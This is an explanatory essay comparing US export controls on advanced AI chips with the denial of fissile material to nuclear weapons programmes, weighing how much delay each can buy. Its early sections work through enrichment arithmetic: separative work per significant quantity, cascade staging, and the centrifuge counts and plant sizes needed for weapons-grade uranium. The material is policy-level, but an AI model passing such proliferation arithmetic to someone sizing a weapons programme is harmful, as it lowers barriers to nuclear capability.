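# How Denying AI Chips Differs from Denying Fissile Material as a Way to Buy Time

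## What is denied in each case, and what it means to buy time

Denial here means withholding a physical input, or the equipment to make it, so that another party reaches a capability later or never. Governments have used it against nuclear weapons programmes for decades by restricting sales of fissile material (the highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium that sustains a nuclear weapon's chain reaction) and of the machinery that produces it. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow Chinese artificial intelligence by withholding advanced chips. Both policies aim to buy time, and how long a supplier can delay the other party depends on what the input does, how hard it is to make and how many others can make it.

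### Fissile material

Producing fissile material is the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp explain in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008). The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, agrees in its primer *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), and treats a country's stock as a guide to how many weapons it could build. A country that wants its own supply can enrich uranium or make plutonium in a reactor.

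Uranium is common, but a bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier isotope (a form of the same element with a different number of neutrons). The two are almost identical chemically, so a producer has to separate them by their small difference in weight. This process, called enrichment, raises the share of uranium-235. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5 per cent. Uranium at 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium is typically at 90 per cent or more.

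Most enrichment now happens in gas centrifuges. A centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that holds a few grams of uranium hexafluoride gas and spins at very high speed. The spin pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the axis a little richer in uranium-235. The gas also circulates up and down the cylinder, which carries the lighter gas to one end and the heavier gas to the other. Pipes draw off the lighter gas as enriched product and the heavier gas as depleted waste. In a single machine, the ratio of uranium-235 to other uranium in the product is only about 1.2 to 1.5 times the ratio in the waste. Operators therefore link centrifuges into a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the output. Even with first-generation machines, 30 to 40 stages in series are enough to reach the levels used in weapons.

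Centrifuges are hard to copy because of the engineering they require. Output rises steeply with rotor speed, and the top speed depends on the strength and lightness of the rotor's material. American scientists tried centrifuges during the Second World War and failed because nobody had yet perfected a reliable bearing for such speeds. An exporting country can refuse to sell special materials and precision parts of this kind.

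Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). A kilogram of uranium in which a fraction x is uranium-235 is assigned the value V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)], and the separative work is the total value of the product and the waste minus the total value of the feed. A plant that starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste therefore needs about 190 SWU for each kilogram of 90 per cent uranium. Most of that work goes into reaching reactor grade, which makes it hard to keep peaceful and military enrichment apart. A cascade built to make reactor fuel can enrich its own product further and begin producing weapons material within days. Wood and colleagues calculate that 1,968 centrifuges of an early Pakistani type, supplied with 3.5 per cent uranium, could produce 90 kg of weapons-grade uranium in a year.

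Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and the producer must then separate it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, well-established chemical methods can separate them, which makes reprocessing easier than enrichment in that respect. However, the spent fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote-handling equipment. A reactor is also harder to hide than a covert centrifuge plant, which could fit into a building of 500 square metres and draw about as much power per square metre as a food services facility.

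The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities, defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that this is the approximate amount at which the agency can no longer exclude the possibility of a weapon, with an allowance for losses in manufacture. People often mistake it for the minimum that a bomb needs. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium. One significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90 per cent is about 28 kg of material and takes about 5,300 SWU to produce, so the plant in the calculation above would make roughly three significant quantities a year.

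States with nuclear industries can refuse to supply these goods. They include the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and China. All seven belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary association of 48 governments formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. The group sets common conditions for nuclear exports, but each government decides whether to license its own.

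### AI chips

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. Most descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first developed to draw images on screens and researchers began using for AI around 2010. Compute is the amount of calculation these chips make available.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides the life of an AI model into development and deployment, both of which use compute. A modern model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the most expensive part of development, a computer repeatedly runs data through the network and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ calculations and that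 of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so ten thousand H100s working at 40 per cent of that speed would need about two months for a training run the size of GPT-4's.

Chips are still needed after training to run the model. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a company may run many copies of the model at once to serve its users. A developer short of chips can therefore train a smaller model, take longer to train a large one, or serve fewer people with the model it has. Training and running models don't use up the chips, so the same chips can start another run when one ends.

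Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak calculating speed. For example, two thousand chips with half the speed of an H100 count as a thousand H100-equivalents. US export rules set their thresholds in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. Without this adjustment, a chip would score higher merely because it was working with shorter, less exact numbers. Both measures use peak speed, but a chip can run much slower if memory cannot deliver data to it fast enough.

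Only a few firms matter for denying chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, from the Dutch company ASML. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, described the thinking behind the controls in a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. According to McGuire, the controls rest on equipment, because ASML, Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make the vast majority of advanced chipmaking tools, and no advanced production line can do without American technology. Washington could therefore claim authority even over chips that foreign companies design and build, as it had done in 2020 to cut the Chinese company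 Huawei off from TSMC. In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, the Biden administration extended this method from one company to a whole country by barring the sale of certain advanced chips to China. Washington has since revised the rules more than once.

Officials were betting that models would keep improving as developers put more compute into them, which would make chips steadily more important. McGuire recalls that some colleagues were certain of this, while others, probably including McGuire, thought it was only a strong possibility.

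### Who compares chips to uranium, and who objects

People compared AI to nuclear technology before the chip controls existed, as Bill Gates did in 2019. The narrower comparison between chips and uranium comes from research on governing AI through compute. Sastry and colleagues, who devote an appendix to the analogy, start by contrasting chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which anyone can copy at almost no cost and several people can use at once. Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them and keep them from a buyer. Large clusters are also conspicuous because they draw so much power, and only a handful of companies can make the chips.

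Belfield, a lead author of that paper, develops the last point. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three, so by that count the chip supply is more concentrated. On this basis, Belfield proposes a non-proliferation agreement for chips, under which states that refused international oversight of their AI developers could not import the most advanced ones. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if more compute stopped producing better models, or if better algorithms or training distributed across many sites made large clusters less necessary.

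People have since used the comparison in arguments over trade. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). That likens chips to finished weapons, a stronger claim than the researchers make. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the uranium comparison to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in April 2026, Huang called it "a lousy analogy", arguing that China can make chips itself. Patel replied that no particular threshold of compute mattered, since any additional amount helps to train a better model. Amodei and Huang both have a commercial interest in the question, since Amodei's company competes with Chinese AI developers and Huang's sells chips.

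The fuller objections come from two essays on AI governance. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero concede in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that bombs and advanced models both require finite physical inputs, and that few actors control them. For them the important similarities stop there. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel without ever enriching to bomb grade or reprocessing, whereas no such line divides a harmless AI model from a harmful one: a system that helps chemists find drugs could help someone else make a neurotoxin. A model is also software, and once its developer has released it openly nobody can call it back. Klyman and Piliero would put the effort into norms of behaviour and risk assessments instead of containment. (Their line between civil and military nuclear work is firmest for countries that buy their fuel. Where a country enriches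 its own, the speed with which a cascade can change over makes it much thinner.)

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) also disputes the physical premise. The commentary describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but the commentary argues that chips do not, because smugglers already move them, Chinese firms may in time learn to make them, and better algorithms can replace some of them. It also argues that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. It concludes that export controls can provide a window of time before competitors catch up.

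### Delay and gap

A window of time can mean either a delay or a gap, and people arguing about chip controls often switch between the two. The delay is the extra time a denied party needs to reach a given capability because of the denial. The gap is the time between the leader reaching a capability and the follower reaching it, whatever the cause. If denial doesn't change the leader's own progress, the gap for any given capability equals the delay plus the gap that would have existed without denial.

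Suppose a leader develops capability A and, two years later, the more advanced capability B. The dates below are invented and given in months after the leader reaches A.

| | Leader reaches it | Follower would have reached it without denial | Follower reaches it under denial | Delay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability A | 0 | 12 | 14 | 2 months | 14 months |
| Capability B | 24 | 26 | 32 | 6 months | 8 months |

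Between A and B the follower has become much better at AI research, and without denial it would have been almost level with the leader. Denial now delays it by six months, up from two, but an observer who saw only the gap shrink from 14 months to 8 would probably conclude that the policy was failing. An observer could just as easily credit denial for a wider gap that it did not cause. If the leader hires better researchers and reaches its next capability half a year sooner, the gap widens by half a year.

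Gaps and delays are also measured differently. An observer can look up both dates needed to measure a gap if the parties publish their results. Measuring a delay requires an estimate of when the result would have come if nobody had withheld anything.

If the leader keeps advancing, a follower can also reach a capability without catching up. Pilz, Heim and Brown model this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As methods improve, a given capability takes less compute, so a developer with a moderate budget eventually reaches what a richer one reached earlier. But by then the richer developer can train a considerably better model, because it has the same improved methods and more compute.

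For a first nuclear weapon, delay is the natural measure, because the capability is fixed and governments want to know how many years later a country will reach it. Discussion of AI is mostly about the gap between countries. McGuire describes the aim of US policy as the largest possible lead over China, and critics of the controls respond that Chinese models are only months behind. Delay to a fixed capability can matter in AI too. Patel's case to Huang rested on one such capability, finding security flaws in software on a large scale. An American company had reached it first, and Patel argued that others could use the time to repair the software before a Chinese model matched it.

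## How long nuclear programmes took under denial

*Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, counts 17 countries that have set out to build a nuclear weapon. The seven that began before 1970 all succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010, three succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. Six gave up, and Iran was still trying when Hymans wrote.

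| Country | Start | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | Weapon |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | Weapon |
| Britain | 1946 | 6 | Weapon |
| France | 1954 | 6 | Weapon |
| China | 1955 | 9 | Weapon |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | Weapon |
| India | 1964 | 10 | Test explosion |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Abandoned |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Weapon |
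| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Weapon |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Abandoned |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Weapon |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Abandoned |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 so far | Open when Hymans wrote |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Abandoned |

The average of 17 years is a poor guide to the later projects because it comes from only three, which took 5, 18 and 29 years. South Africa, at 5 years, was quicker than five of the seven early builders. The evidence for a fall in the success rate is stronger. If the starting date had made no difference, the chance of all six failures being later projects would have been about 1 per cent. An average over successes also leaves out the years other countries spent on projects that failed. With those years included, the early projects had seven successes in 53 years of work, and the later ones had three in 159.

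These durations depend on what counts as a project. Hymans started from a list by two other political scientists, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, and kept only countries whose leaders had decided to pursue the bomb. That excludes Sweden, Switzerland and Taiwan, which explored the idea without committing to it. He measured each project from that decision to the first successful test, or to the first usable weapon if the country skipped the test, as Israel and Pakistan are thought to have done. He counted failed projects as ending when the country gave up.

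Hymans dropped Argentina from the list because his own research had convinced him that it never had a weapons project, and he added Syria, whose reactor became known only in 2007. He also counted Yugoslavia as a full project because President Tito had directly ordered a bomb in 1974. He dates the end of North Korea's project to 2009 because he treats its 2006 test as a failure. Using 2006 instead would lower the later average only to about 16 years. Israel's 15 years is probably the least certain figure, since Israel has never announced a test. Excluding Israel would lower the early average from 7.6 years to 6.3. Hymans calls the data "hardly unimpeachable" but reports that other researchers' lists show the same trends.

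### Why the length of a programme is not the delay

Denial can account for only part of the time these programmes took, and nobody knows how long North Korea or Pakistan would have needed if suppliers had been willing to sell.

The ten-year difference between the early and later averages is the delay caused by denial only if the later countries, left alone, would have worked as fast as the early ones. Most of the later countries had weaker industries and governments, so they might have been slower anyway. But they also had decades of published science to draw on, and most had run a research reactor for years before deciding to build a bomb, so some might have been faster.

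Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, veterans of the American weapons programme whom Hymans quotes, estimate that an unhindered programme should take a well-industrialised country less than three years. A former head of Israeli military intelligence estimated four to five years for almost any industrialised country. Around 1960, American officials forecast that a non-industrial country such as Cuba or Egypt would need about eight years and help from a more advanced country to reach the bomb with centrifuges, according to papers published in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk*. Compared with that forecast, Pakistan's 18 years would imply a delay of about a decade.

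Forecasts of when a country will build a nuclear weapon have a bad record. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) reports that most official American and Israeli estimates made in the 1990s predicted an Iranian bomb by 2000, and that officials then moved the date to 2005, then to 2010, then to 2015. Iran took 25 years just to begin accumulating uranium enriched to 20 per cent. It began enriching to 60 per cent in 2021, but had still not tested a weapon when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025. A forecaster who assumes that only engineering matters will interpret every missed date as a delay, and will be tempted to credit whatever outside pressure was in force at the time.

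The six abandoned projects raise another difficulty, because a country that gives up never gets the weapon and has no delay to measure. Most of these projects also ended for reasons other than a shortage of equipment. South Korea stopped under pressure from the United States, its main ally. War ended Iraq's project in 1991. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, though Hymans notes that Syria's intentions remain uncertain, as does whether the strike ended the project. Yugoslavia's scientists gradually left for better jobs in the West. Libya gave up its equipment in 2003 after failing to make it work.

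### What slowed the later projects down

Hymans's own answer is bad management. A bomb project needs thousands of scientists and technicians to solve unfamiliar problems together, and they do this well when their superiors provide resources and leave technical decisions to them. Settled rules in government departments make it hard for a leader to interfere in those decisions. Interference is easy where everything depends on the ruler's favour, and officials there learn to say what the ruler wants to hear. Most of the early builders had governments that ran by settled rules, while most of the later ones had governments that depended on the ruler's favour.

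In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team how long the first centrifuge would take to build. The engineer thought two years but was afraid to say so and answered one, and Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush, the team cracked an expensive rotor on its first test run. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had spent about a billion dollars over roughly a decade and had made no highly enriched uranium of its own.

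Iraq had some fissile material, which France and Russia had supplied as reactor fuel in the 1970s under international inspection. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq tried to turn this fuel into a single bomb within months but made almost no progress, according to Hymans (2013) in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*. Suppliers had failed to deny Iraq the material, but it still couldn't produce a weapon. Libya had a similar experience with equipment. In 1997 it bought a complete centrifuge plant from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and when inspectors arrived six years later, much of it was still in packing crates.

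China was poor, isolated and recovering from famine, yet it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its own schedule. Hymans gives much of the credit to Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who protected the scientists from Mao's political campaigns.

Other scholars agree that management matters but doubt that it explains so much. In a symposium on the book, McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), Gaurav Kampani points out that Saddam largely left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, but they achieved little. Kampani blames Iraq's shortage of skilled people and its weak industry, and asks why the same regime managed to build ballistic missiles and chemical weapons. Denial should hurt a country with little industry more, because it has to import more, whereas bad management would have slowed Iraq whatever foreigners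 sold it.

Matthew Fuhrmann, another contributor, thinks Hymans dismisses leaders' resolve too quickly. The United States built its bomb in three years during a world war, while Brazil's need for one faded as its region became safer. Hymans replies that his list already leaves out countries that were only exploring. He also notes that France took less than six years although several of its prime ministers tried to shelve the project. He suspects that leaders often lose interest because a programme is going badly. Fuhrmann's point probably holds for Brazil but is harder to apply to North Korea, which kept going for 29 years.

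The countries seeking the bomb also changed around 1970, from mostly industrialised to mostly not. Income alone does not explain the results, because the countries that succeeded were on average poorer when they started than those that failed ($3,773 a head against $5,520, in 1990 dollars). But many of the countries best placed to build a bomb quickly were no longer trying. Nearly all of them had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and under which members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. If the treaty persuaded capable countries not to seek the bomb, it would have raised the average length of projects without slowing any of those that remained.

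Supply controls could also have contributed to the slowdown. Hymans objects that the slowdown began some twenty years before the early 1990s, but export controls and inspections were feeble until then, when governments lengthened the lists of controlled goods and began to enforce them. His dates support this. Six of the ten later projects had ended by 1991, and only two of those, South Africa's and Pakistan's, had succeeded. The success rate had therefore fallen from seven out of seven to two out of six before serious controls existed.

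Weak controls could still cause some delay. In 1954, long before the treaty, the United States stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil (National Security Archive, 2015). Hymans himself describes Iraq's programme as depending on unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers, which a government that could buy openly would not have needed. Having to improvise hurts a badly run programme more, so some of the delay Hymans attributes to management may be the combined effect of bad management and denial. The historical record is not enough to separate the two.

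### Kemp's case that controls no longer hold

If denial caused much of the slowdown, fissile material should be hard to make without foreign supplies. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former adviser to the US State Department, argues that this stopped being hard decades ago. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British government studies. He concludes that nearly any state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials.

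Fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the study. Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could now match that level of staff and resources, because the technology needed for a bomb has not advanced in half a century and ordinary manufacturing has caught up with it. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

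The plant needed to enrich uranium for a bomb became much smaller after the Second World War. During the war, the United States enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in a plant that employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would have fitted into a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that such a plant would cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

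On Kemp's account, denial can delay a country by no more than the time it needs to make the denied item itself. Refusing to sell a centrifuge to a country that could develop one in three years delays it by three years at most, and by less if it starts development before the refusal. The maximum delay shrinks as manufacturing skill spreads. Kemp would therefore put more effort into addressing the reasons countries want a bomb, such as threats from their neighbours.

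Kemp's evidence differs from Hymans's because Kemp counts a working centrifuge as success, and most of the countries that had one never built a bomb. Italy and Sweden are among them, and neither was a poor country trying to work in secret. The number of states that mastered the centrifuge shows that it is within reach, but not that Libya or Syria could have mastered it, as Kemp accepts. He thinks that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because they could not run a research programme, and that export controls can make such a weakness worse. He also accepts that controls still hold back more advanced centrifuges and other ways of making fissile material.

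### Evidence that controls still slow countries down

The countries that caused the most alarm did not build their centrifuges alone. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on how the machines spread, concludes that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea lacked the ability to make them and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. This need not contradict Kemp's view that a country could do without such purchases, because a country that could manage alone in ten years may still prefer to buy parts if that takes five. If suppliers then block the purchases, it loses up to five years. Iran's slow progress fits this explanation, but it also fits Hymans's, and Iran's centrifuges were also sabotaged, including by the Stuxnet computer worm in 2010.

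*Importing the Bomb* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, compared countries that had received sensitive assistance from another state with countries that had not. Sensitive assistance meant help designing a weapon, a significant supply of weapons-grade material, or help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Countries that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. If such help speeds up a programme, refusing it should slow the programme down.

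How much denial slows a programme is less clear, partly because governments choose whom to help and may favour those already likely to succeed. Hymans expects foreign help to do a great deal for a well-run programme and little for a badly run one. In his reply to McAllister and colleagues, he cites supporting statistical tests from Alexander Montgomery's chapter "Stop Helping Me". If he is right, denial takes most from well-run programmes, which are also best able to replace what they have lost.

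Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) explains why the effect may be hard to see in a list of projects. In the late 1970s American law began to threaten countries with the loss of aid if they pursued enrichment or reprocessing. Miller found that the threat worked mainly by deterring countries that depended on the United States from starting. Countries that started anyway had usually decided that they could withstand the penalties, so sanctions seldom stopped them. The policy therefore looks like a failure when judged only by the programmes that went ahead, because the countries it deterred are left out. Sanctions withhold aid and trade in general, while export controls withhold specific goods such as centrifuges, but the same bias would hide the effect of export controls if they had deterred some governments from trying.

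### A model of an interrupted project

No one can observe how long the same nuclear programme would have taken without denial, so a group at the US Naval Postgraduate School tried to calculate the delay. In *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006) broke the work down into tasks, from refining uranium ore to assembling the weapon, and estimated the time, labour, energy and money each would take. In *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009), the same five researchers estimated how long an opponent could delay the project.

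The imagined country is a medium-sized developing one with power reactors, good universities, a modern chemical industry and its own uranium. It belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and works in secret. It plans to make six simple Hiroshima-type uranium bombs a year, which requires 250 kg of highly enriched uranium annually. It can enrich by centrifuge, by gaseous diffusion (forcing uranium gas through porous barriers, as at Oak Ridge) or by an aerodynamic method that drives the gas around tight curves.

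Some tasks must wait for others, and the longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, determines when the project ends. A delay elsewhere may not postpone the end, because the country would have had to wait for other tasks anyway. The best target can still lie off the critical path. In an example from Brown and colleagues, attacking any task on the critical path of a short project delays the project by two weeks. Attacking one task off the path, which has two weeks to spare, delays that task by six weeks, so the project finishes four weeks late.

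The calculation has two players: an opponent trying to delay the project as long as possible and a country trying to finish it as soon as possible. The opponent chooses which tasks to obstruct by embargo, sabotage or bombing. Each obstruction adds a fixed number of weeks to its task, and the opponent can obstruct only a few. The country sees what the opponent has done and responds by moving money to other tasks or switching to a different enrichment method.

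Left alone, the country finishes in 260 weeks, or five years. The delays below are the longest the opponent could find, and the ranges cover two different budgets for the country.

| Tasks obstructed | Weeks to finish | Delay in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 0 |
| One | 312–316 | 52–56 |
| Two | 340–350 | 80–90 |
| Three | 352 | 92 |
| Four | 368 | 108 |

One well-chosen obstruction delays the country by about a year, and four delay it by about two years. The first two obstructions cause most of that delay. The search did not always find the opponent's best plan, but the mathematical upper limit on the delay from four obstructions is about two and a half years. Secrecy adds little delay. If the country never notices two obstructions and so doesn't adjust, it finishes in 356 weeks, only a few weeks later than if it had known about them.

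Brown and colleagues also model a case in which the country buys highly enriched uranium instead of making it. The country then finishes in 208 weeks, only a year sooner, because it still needs about 140 weeks of preparation to work with the uranium, which it would otherwise do while building and running the enrichment plant. In this model, then, refusing to sell the finished material delays a country able to enrich by about one year. India's experience is consistent with this. It was the only country on Hymans's list with ready access to separated plutonium when it began, and it still took ten years.

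These figures depend on how long the researchers assumed each obstruction would hold up its task, and they describe their assumptions as modest. A supplier group that kept a vital part out of reach for five years would cause a longer delay than the model allows. The model's opponent also acts only once, before the project starts, whereas real governments can keep adding obstacles. However, export controls could not produce all of the delay in the model. The most vulnerable task in every version was loading the cascade, when operators fill the linked enrichment machines with uranium gas. A government can refuse to sell pumps and pipes, but it would probably need sabotage or bombs to interrupt the loading of a finished cascade.

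The five-year starting point is also optimistic, because it assumes a competent country that plans its work almost perfectly. Only the United States, the Soviet Union and South Africa have completed a nuclear programme in five years or less. A real programme has more slack in its schedule, which could either absorb an obstruction or turn it into months of confusion.

### How much delay the record supports

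For a capable and reasonably well-run country, the best-supported estimate of the delay is one to two years, though it comes from a model and includes the effect of measures harsher than refusing to sell. The delay could be close to zero if the country had begun making its own equipment early. Kemp's evidence matters most for such countries, because they can replace what others withhold.

The delay was probably longer for countries with weak industry or poor management, perhaps several years, because they take longer to find substitutes for what they cannot buy. Pakistan, North Korea and Iran are the most likely examples. Denial could have delayed one of them by ten years, but an average of ten years for the later projects would attribute the entire slowdown to denial, and much of it came before controls were serious. Libya, the extreme case, obtained most of what suppliers were trying to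 keep from it and still made almost no progress, so denial cannot have delayed it much.

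## Why the amount of fissile material stays fixed while the compute needed falls

A country whose suppliers refuse to sell it centrifuges can still enrich uranium with the machines it manages to build. The time it then needs is the separative work for one bomb, S, divided by the separative work its plant does in a year, C:

T = S / C

Producing one significant quantity of 90 per cent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,300 SWU, or 5,000 in round numbers. If each centrifuge does 1 SWU a year, 5,000 machines need one year and 500 need ten. Cutting capacity by any factor multiplies the time by the same factor.

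Inventions hardly change S, because the separative work needed for a bomb depends on the uranium and not on the machine. It is the same for a 1960s centrifuge as for a modern one. Enrichment became far cheaper between wartime Oak Ridge and the small plants of the 1960s because each unit of separative work took less electricity and labour, but a bomb still needed as many units as before. A better centrifuge raises C, but only for a country that has one, and suppliers can refuse to sell them.

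Better bomb designs somewhat reduce the amount of fissile material needed. The simple bombs in the Naval Postgraduate School's model take about 42 kg of highly enriched uranium each, compared with the 28 kg in the IAEA's significant quantity, and the US Department of Energy's figure for plutonium is half the IAEA's. Savings of this size shorten the work by a third or a half, but a country can make them only once.

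A stock of partly enriched uranium saves more time. Wood and colleagues calculate that 36 cascades of an early Pakistani centrifuge could make about 90 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, and three times as much from uranium already enriched to 3.5 per cent. Each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes the same total enrichment work either way, but about two-thirds of that work has already been done in the enriched stock.

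The ten-year figure also depends on the plant never growing. If the country with 500 machines steadily adds 500 more each year, it finishes in a little over three and a half years. Export controls on centrifuges and their parts are meant to prevent that growth.

### The time to reach an AI capability

The compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls as training methods improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example: if methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needs only about 1,000 in 2024. If methods never improved, the compute needed would stay fixed, like the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. A developer with a tenth of the chips would then have to run them ten times as long, so a three-month training run would take two and a half years.

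Suppose a capability takes an amount of compute R today, and the requirement falls at a continuous rate *a*, so that after *t* years it is Re^(−*at*). The denied party can put an amount C into a training run today, and this grows at a rate *b*, to Ce^(*bt*). The party reaches the capability when the two amounts are equal, which happens after ln(R/C)/(*a* + *b*) years. If a supplier cuts the party's compute by a factor *k*, C becomes C/*k* and the time becomes ln(*k*R/C)/(*a* + *b*). Subtracting the first time from the second leaves

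delay = ln(*k*) / (*a* + *b*)

The starting amounts cancel, so the delay is the same whether a capability is one year or five years away. The formula does not apply to a capability the party can already reach. For example, a party with ten times the compute it needs still has enough after a tenfold cut.

The rates *a* and *b* are the natural logarithms of the yearly factors. If the requirement falls threefold a year, *a* is about 1.1, and a tenfold cut delays a party whose compute stays constant by 2.3/1.1, or about 2.1 years. If the party's compute also grows 4.5-fold a year, *b* is about 1.5 and the delay shrinks to about 11 months. Both cases are illustrations, not forecasts. A second tenfold cut would add the same delay again, 2.1 years or 11 months, while in the uranium example it would raise the total from ten years to a hundred.

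Exponential growth in centrifuges would shorten a nuclear delay in much the same way. But a country has to build or buy each additional centrifuge, while a developer can use a better training method on the chips it already has.

### Where the efficiency gains come from

Some gains come from the design of the network. In the late 2010s, developers of language models replaced long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text one word at a time, with the Transformer, which compares all the words in a passage at once. In 2022 researchers showed that many models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on, and that training a smaller model on more text produced better results with the same compute. Developers call this change Chinchilla rebalancing, after the model that demonstrated it.

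Better data may matter more than better algorithms. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two models' algorithms are not very different. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from filtering web text, choosing a better mix of training data and using other models to generate new text. He is not sure that data can explain all of it, because some studies that tried to exclude model-generated text still found very fast gains.

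Other gains come after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers use methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. In 2024 this produced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On some science and mathematics tests, they needed roughly a tenth of the training compute that earlier models would have needed for the same score. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares this gain to the gain from the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, and calculates that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models without this kind of reasoning and has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared.

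OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, excluding the effects of post-training. It was about the same for GPT-4 and for GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. Some of that progress took extra compute, though, since OpenAI was also using more of it for post-training.

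### How fast the requirement falls

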